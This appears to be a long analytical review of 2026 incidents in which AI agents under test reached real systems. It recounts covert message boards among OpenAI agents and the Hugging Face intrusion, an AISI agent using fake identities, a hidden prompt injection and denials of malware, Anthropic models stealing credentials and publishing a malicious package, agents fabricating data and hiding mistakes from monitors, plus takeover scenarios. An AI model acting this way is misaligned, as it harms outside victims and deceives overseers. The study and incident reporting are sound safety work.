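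That list does not include the break-in at Hugging Face, so this judgement does not show that a single agent would have failed there. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to one instance of the research model. Wijk and colleagues trace the stolen logins and the first file theft to one agent, and the first commands run on a Hugging Face server to another. In both accounts, a few agents made the crucial discoveries and hundreds then copied or extended them.

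This gives the capability objection some support. If the agents hadn't been skilled enough to find new flaws, they would have had little worth sharing on the board. They also clearly needed no help with some steps. In May, one agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file, apparently on its own initiative. On 9 July, two agents separately took over the machines they were running on.

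But the agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers already had logins, a working method for reading files and better internet access from the board, and most of the board's users were working on the same problem. A lone agent would have had to find or build all of this within its own budget.

A direct test would run the same weights on the same tasks, but give each agent its own copy of Artifactory so that nothing one agent wrote could reach another. If the isolated agents broke into Hugging Face's systems (or a realistic imitation of them) about as often as the agents that shared one copy, the board mattered little. Nobody has reported such a test. OpenAI locked the research model away after the incident, and the investigators could not run it.

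### Was this a frozen model?

In July, OpenAI was evaluating the agents, not training them, so their weights should have stayed the same throughout the attack. In that sense, this was a frozen model with an improvised external memory. However, OpenAI says it had trained the research model while the earlier board and the route to the internet existed.

OpenAI's review of past training found agents that wrote notes in shared systems, as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and began to cooperate. Training then reinforced the cooperation. OpenAI thinks the habit came from legitimate training with a tool for working in teams, and that it probably made it more obvious to the agents in July that they could use Artifactory as a message board. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised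 communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data that they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

The notation from the start of this report helps to separate the effects. Write θ₀ for a model's weights before any training with the board, θ₁ for the weights afterwards, and ∅ for an empty store. Three distributions matter:

p_θ₀(a | x, ∅),  p_θ₁(a | x, ∅),  p_θ₁(a | x, M_t).

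The first and second differ in what the model learned in its weights, and the second and third differ in what the notes added. When OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July, it emptied the store but kept θ₁, so the events of July include the second and third but not the first.

The old messages were gone after the replacement, yet agents set up new boards within about a day of the restart. They did so at least twice on 8 July, by different methods, and the founder of the main board did not know about the other one. Surviving notes are unlikely to explain this. Agents had also put material on Hugging Face in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

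Clearing the store deleted what the agents had written but didn't remove their tendency to start a message board, because a reset only returns a frozen model to how it behaves without memory.

It is less clear that this tendency came from training with the earlier board. The agents that left the first notes in May had no board to learn from, so a capable model that was stuck on a task and had somewhere to write could come up with the idea without that training. How quickly the behavior returned in July does suggest learning. In May, agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet two weeks after the first note, while in July they reached an outside website within about a day of the restart. But the July agents were working on hacking tasks, which naturally lead to probing, and there may have been more of them. Running an earlier version of the model in the July environment would help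 settle the question.

The effect of the notes is clearer in the events of 19 July. Agents built on a different internal model regained administrator access using keys and code that the earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory. That model had gone through different later training, and the useful information was in the store.

| Episode | Were earlier agents' notes available? | What happened |
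|---|---|---|
| 8 July, after the replacement | Apparently not | Agents set up new boards in new ways |
| 9 July, the founder's handover | Yes | A new agent took over projects and findings |
| 19 July, a different model | Yes | Agents regained administrator rights with leftover keys and code |

These episodes suggest that the agents' skill and their readiness to look for other agents came from the weights, whether or not the May board had taught them that readiness. The notes supplied particular facts, such as logins, working methods and who was doing what.

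GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the board, and one of them repeated an attack on a different Hugging Face server. OpenAI says that agents learned to use improvised channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", but it names only the research model and does not say whether Sol encountered the board in training. If Sol did not, its agents took part because of what they read on the board and whatever general habits they already had. That would make Sol a clearer case than the research model, and close to the situation the access argument describes.

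Sol agents also seem to have been less likely to join the attack. They account for 122 of the 1,196 records the investigators found by searching for users of the main board, but only about 5% of the attackers. Based on those figures, roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined, compared with about 60% of the others. The figures are rounded, and the two groups may have had different budgets or started at different times. OpenAI describes the models as similar in scale, so if the difference is real, training probably explains more of it than size does.

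### Impossible tasks, persistence and missing safeguards

No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, and many of these are probably impossible. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to use the board. Part of the effect may come from time, because agents work longer on hard tasks and have more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed an agent, and in these tests it allowed some agents far more than its products do. Training the research model to persist would also have raised participation, since an agent that gives up stops looking for other options.

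Training had also rewarded cheating directly. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see. It got into the place where the program was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. Nakano and colleagues had warned in 2021 that training could have this effect.

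Another cause was that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. It wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, and with much simpler instructions. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its products cut the rate by more than 99%.

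The description implies that the weights and the network were the same in both conditions. If so, this is a very large effect for something that changes neither ability nor access. It suggests that the July attack is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's customers would see such behaviour. But OpenAI does not name the model it tested, its researchers no longer had access to the research model, and the result favours its own products.

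Ordinary security mistakes mattered too. OpenAI wanted to keep thousands of agents apart, but they were using one program that they all had write access to. Staff saw the board in May and again in June without stopping it, and OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It has since introduced monitoring that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

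OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. That combination may have been rare, but its parts were not. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have too.

The shared store still mattered alongside these other causes. Without it, an agent with an impossible task and a habit of cheating would still have probed its surroundings, but it would have had to do so alone. It is hard to say how much of the harm the store caused, because all the causes were present at once and nobody has removed them one at a time.

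### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues had nearly complete records for the days they studied. They estimate that the agents in their records produced well over 95% of the activity on the main board. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose which days they studied and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

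The volume of material was a larger problem. Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an obviously deceptive act was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol misled them on purpose, but they can't rule it out.

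The investigation's limits matter most for the question of frozen weights. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the events of May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the evidence that the research model learned to use improvised channels in training comes from OpenAI alone. The account of what the board did in July is better supported, because outsiders read the messages themselves.

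### Cotra's warning and the replies to it

Cotra also gave a personal view, which she does not attribute to METR or her fellow investigators. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for the answers. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file it was not supposed to see. She wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway from such cases to a full AI takeover.

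She expects that within about six months, a group of agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The group might disable the systems meant to detect it, recruit newer and more capable models, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work. She concedes that the July agents were not trying very hard to hide from people, since they were trying to deceive the automated scorer. But she thinks they could easily have done so, and that a later group might leave no clear warning.

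One reader listed ways AI might take over, from a robot coup to new biological weapons, and doubted that most of them could be available within six months. Another replied that her six months referred only to the first step, the hidden operation, not the takeover. A third questioned whether the agents were pursuing an aim of their own, since they may just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and messages and deception were useful for that. Someone else asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no outside connection.

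The idea that the agents were only pursuing their tasks fits most of the record, since their elaborate projects were aimed at getting a passing score. It fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chance of success to help others, although many of these believed they had already failed, and OpenAI had trained the research model to cooperate. Even if the idea is right, it is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion regardless of the agents' goal.

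Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. Her scenario would also require agents to have a goal that outlasts their task, which the July agents did not show. Their notes lasted beyond individual runs and later agents picked them up, but those agents had similar tasks and the same goal. It would be much stronger evidence for her view if agents with unrelated, solvable tasks found such a board and carried on its projects anyway.

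## Agents that reached the live internet during tests and training

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In the weeks after the break-in, a British government institute and other AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had also acted against outsiders on the live internet. Most of these agents worked alone or nearly alone, without a message board shared by hundreds of others, so their cases give a better idea of what internet access does without shared memory.

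### 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, provides the most useful figures because it published the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. Seven models made 122 runs in total.

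The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would match what a skilled human attacker can do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking work in public products. Nobody had told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone or not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task.

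In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

(AISI gives the total of 10 runs and the single run for Sol, and the nine for Mythos follow by subtraction.)

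The overall rate is about 8%, with 21% for Mythos and 3% for Sol. The evidence that Mythos is the riskier model is weaker than the table suggests, because the runs weren't independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos agent, and some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. If the runs had been independent, a gap this large between two equally risky models would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

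AISI's public account does not name the other five models, so their clean record could reflect weaker skills, better training or luck. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would still have nine clean runs in a row about 13% of the time.

### The attack on an open-source project

The most serious episode lasted 34.5 hours. Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline from AISI's technical report:

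1. A Mythos agent searched GitHub for words related to its challenge and found a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the task.
2. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code.
3. It posted a bug report with a hidden prompt injection, meant to make other people's coding agents run a script. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names.
4. A suspicious member of the public tried the code in a sandbox, which the agent could briefly enter. Someone then warned publicly that the change contained malware.
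5. The agent denied this. It had a second account, posing as another person, declare the code safe, and timed the comment so that it would look independent.

The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*, it switched to Danish for a Danish-speaking maintainer. The attack failed because a maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff discovered the episode on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour.

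Write access let the agent open the accounts and send the emails itself. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible, but most runs under them went as AISI intended.

AISI says its evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The agent's mistake about the project suggests it thought at least some of what it found was part of the exercise. Its efforts to appear independent show it expected somebody to read the comments, but an agent that thought it was in a simulation might expect that too.

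### Notes left on GitHub for later agents

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them.

The agents had turned part of a public website into a shared store of notes, which is very close to what Habryka warned about in 2022. His argument included no reason for a model to leave such notes, but here the challenge provided one. Later agents had the same task, which probably also helped them find the notes.

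AISI's description does not show how much the later agents gained from it. Without it, they might have opened their own accounts, as the earlier agent had. To measure the effect, AISI would have to rerun the challenge with each agent's posts hidden from the others.

### The companies that Anthropic's models broke into

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. All three took place in or around test environments built by a partner company, Irregular. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden code.

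According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring used in Anthropic's products, but had gone through their usual safety training.

Three models reacted differently when they reached real systems:

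- **Claude Opus 4.7.** The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, and it carried on regardless.
- **Claude Mythos 5.** Setup instructions in the exercise named a Python package that did not exist, so Claude published a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's systems.
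- **An unreleased research model.** It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it noticed that the machine had no connection with the exercise.

To publish the package, Mythos needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. After failing to find money for a phone number, it found an email provider that didn't require one. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

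On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins.

These cases are strong evidence that internet access can matter by itself. Claude's task was to break into a server, and its techniques would have been a correct answer against the fictional company. They resulted in a real break-in because of a network setting that nobody had checked, with no change to the weights or the prompt. However, the capability objection is right that a sealed network protects outsiders only from models that can't get out of it, and OpenAI's agents had just shown that some can.

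Shared memory does not appear to have played a part in the break-ins. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a review of the year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, notes that each agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours and that Anthropic found no coordination.

### Did the models really think it was a simulation?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the test setup than of alignment, because the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. But by September, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the convenient answer.

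Two follow-up experiments support the change of view. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answers, the model was more willing to admit that it might be doing harm. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. A model's statements about its surroundings are therefore doubtful evidence of what guided its actions. The second experiment also shows that clearer information can reduce harm without changing the weights or tools.

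OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has suggested, according to The Decoder, that a model may recognise a hacking test as similar to training tasks in which only finishing earned a reward. It would then pursue the goal single-mindedly, without the cautious habits it learned in other settings. This would explain why safety training failed to stop models that behave well in ordinary conversation. Browser tests showed the same kind of gap between chat and tool use, but nobody has yet tested Schulman's explanation on these incidents.

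### Ordinary data requests that led to hacking attempts

Agents have targeted other people's systems during harmless tasks as well as hacking tests. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found examples in public records from urlquery.net, a website-scanning service, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. On three occasions between 25 May and 21 June 2026, agents trying to collect data ran into an obstacle and began probing the data provider for security flaws. The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

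In the Australian case, a security service blocked the agent's download of a public dataset. Minutes later, the agent tried unsuccessfully to attack the site. It then got the same public file from a server the institute used for testing. Transluce linked two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents based on their targets, methods and timing.

These agents were in training, so their weights could change between runs. Transluce found the same pattern of escalation as early as March and considered it consistent with learning across training runs, but not proof of it. If the agents did learn to escalate in training, deleting their notes would not remove the habit.

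OpenAI has disclosed other cases from training. One model, asked for figures on county earnings, searched GitHub for other people's leaked access keys and logged in with one. When this did not produce the data, the model invented nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. Another model uploaded a file of its own to the internet to cite as a source. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues had warned of nearly the same behavior, in which a model edits Wikipedia to create a source it can cite.

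The Australian government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built an offline imitation of the case from public reports. It included a restricted area that the agent could open with a sign-in still saved in its browser. Five current models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 sessions in a control version.

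The five models came from four companies and each session was short, so the behaviour does not require OpenAI's particular training or notes from earlier runs. It may not even require hacking, since a person who finds a browser already signed in might also click through without much thought. But an imitation cannot show how the original agent reasoned or what it did with the files, because only OpenAI has those records.

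The table compares the cases for which there is enough detail.

| Case | What the agent wrote about its surroundings | Help from other runs | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Mixed | Accounts and notes on GitHub | Fixed | Attacks on real people, no known harm |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real | None reported | Fixed | Stolen credentials, access to live data |
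| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Decided it was in a simulation | None reported | Fixed | Malicious code on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, research model | Assumed a simulation, then stopped | None reported | Fixed | One company's application breached |
| Agents probing data providers | Not visible in public records | Possible learning in training | In training | Attacks failed |

Other developers have had similar problems. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test, according to Digital Health Insights. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) covers an incident at Google alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Knowing only that a breach happened isn't enough to tell whether memory, training or a faulty test setup caused it.

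### Do stronger models do this more often?

The results so far don't support the rival prediction, that harm rises with capability, if harm is measured by how often models misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when Anthropic reran its incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. In July, Anthropic had noted that only the most recent of the three models stopped by itself, though it warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

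Wang and colleagues provide a wider test. They collected 253 reports of agents causing harm and built 108 offline imitations of 96 incidents. Each has a hazard that the original report blamed, such as test software connected to a company's live database. Nearly all also have a control version without the hazard. The researchers ran five models three times in each version, and a program checked whether the harm had occurred. For a model M, they estimated

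τ_M = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

The table shows the share of sessions with harm when the hazard was present. The last column covers nine imitations in which the original agent had gone beyond its task. These are the closest match to the cases above.

| Model | All imitations | Those with no attacker | Agent went beyond its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 20% | 21% |
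| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 24% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 29% | 27% |

In the control versions, the overall rate was at most 1%. The researchers had designed these versions so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm, which largely guaranteed a low rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents with the same tools are almost harmless when nothing dangerous is within reach. The experiment shows that current models quite often mishandle ordinary hazards, but it does not compare models with and without access.

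In 51 of the imitations, none of the five models caused the reported harm. Older or weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, caused it in 23 of those 51 in the same setup. One of these harms was a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet. In these 23 cases, greater capability or better training had removed the harm. However, the researchers tried the weaker models only where the stronger ones had behaved well, so this does not show that weaker models are worse overall.

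On 63 of the imitations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, while the five earlier models ranged from 15% to 35%. The researchers left out another 30 imitations in which Anthropic's safety filter had returned empty replies.

Wang and colleagues also used a weaker model to test the first step of the Hugging Face incident. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers and left half of them without the key they needed to finish their task. When a line in a configuration file mentioned a message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help, the first after about a minute. When that line mentioned a read-only server instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. So even without OpenAI's training, a fairly weak model will use a message board when it is stuck and can see that one exists. No agent shared a key, because none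 of those that had one opened the board.

How often a model misbehaves is only part of the risk:

expected harm per run = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × damage.

Training and instructions probably affect mainly the first term, while capability has more effect on the other two. A small model can send money to the wrong address, but it could hardly run several false identities for a day and a half in two languages. The rival prediction may therefore be right about the worst harm a model could do, even though newer models seem to attempt harm less often. None of these studies compared the damage done by weak and strong models on the same task, so the size of capability's effect on damage is unknown.

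### How far the published rates can be trusted

The reported rates differ widely because they measure different things. AISI found unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, in about one run in 12. Anthropic's first report found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, but that rate is based on 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The report does not give the number of runs that had a working connection. A follow-up letter published by the office of US Representative Greg Casar asks Anthropic which models, dates and kinds of test the figure covers.

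Neither rate applies to the versions customers use, because both organisations had removed safeguards that those versions have. Anthropic believes that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Agents also cause harm in ordinary use, but it is usually a different kind of harm than in the tests. Wang and colleagues found 72 reported incidents with real-world harm, 62 of which involved no attacker. The most common result was lost data, as when a coding agent deleted its user's live database. In the researchers' main examples, the victims had chosen to use the agent, so these cases are weaker evidence than the tests for the claim that agents harm people who never agreed to take part.

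OpenAI reviewed its own agents' activity on the web and reported on 25 September that most of the actions were mundane and most of the problem cases minor. But when agents are very active, even a small proportion of serious cases can be a large number. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI expects that its review of agent logs "will take months to complete", and that the company has been notifying dozens of outside organisations.

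Even the company training a model can take weeks to notice a problem. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes wrote instructions to hide its mistakes into the summaries it used to continue long tasks, and it often followed them later. OpenAI's monitor checked only 20% of the samples and detected this behavior after six weeks. The summaries served as memory, so someone checking only the model's latest answer could easily have missed the cause.

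METR's collection of incidents has similar limits. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The cases were collected for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of whether agents inside AI companies could start running without permission and beyond the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment. In 25 of the cases the agent exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five its deception might have survived a closer check by the user. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. It also judged that agents were far from able to keep running without permission against a determined effort to shut them down.

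That judgement was made before the July incidents, in which OpenAI's agents worked out ways to falsify records of their actions. The 44 cases also can't be used to calculate a rate or rank companies. METR took 18 from its own tests, picking the most interesting of more than 100 examples of cheating. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models, and only three came from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more detail will therefore appear more often, even if its models behave no worse.

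The law does little to correct this. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these narrowly. For example, deceptive behaviour by a model counts only if it greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, nearly all of the incidents they studied appear to fall outside the law. They argue that a better system would count both the failures and the cases in which safeguards worked. Of the incident reports they examined, only AISI's gave the number of runs in which something could have gone wrong.
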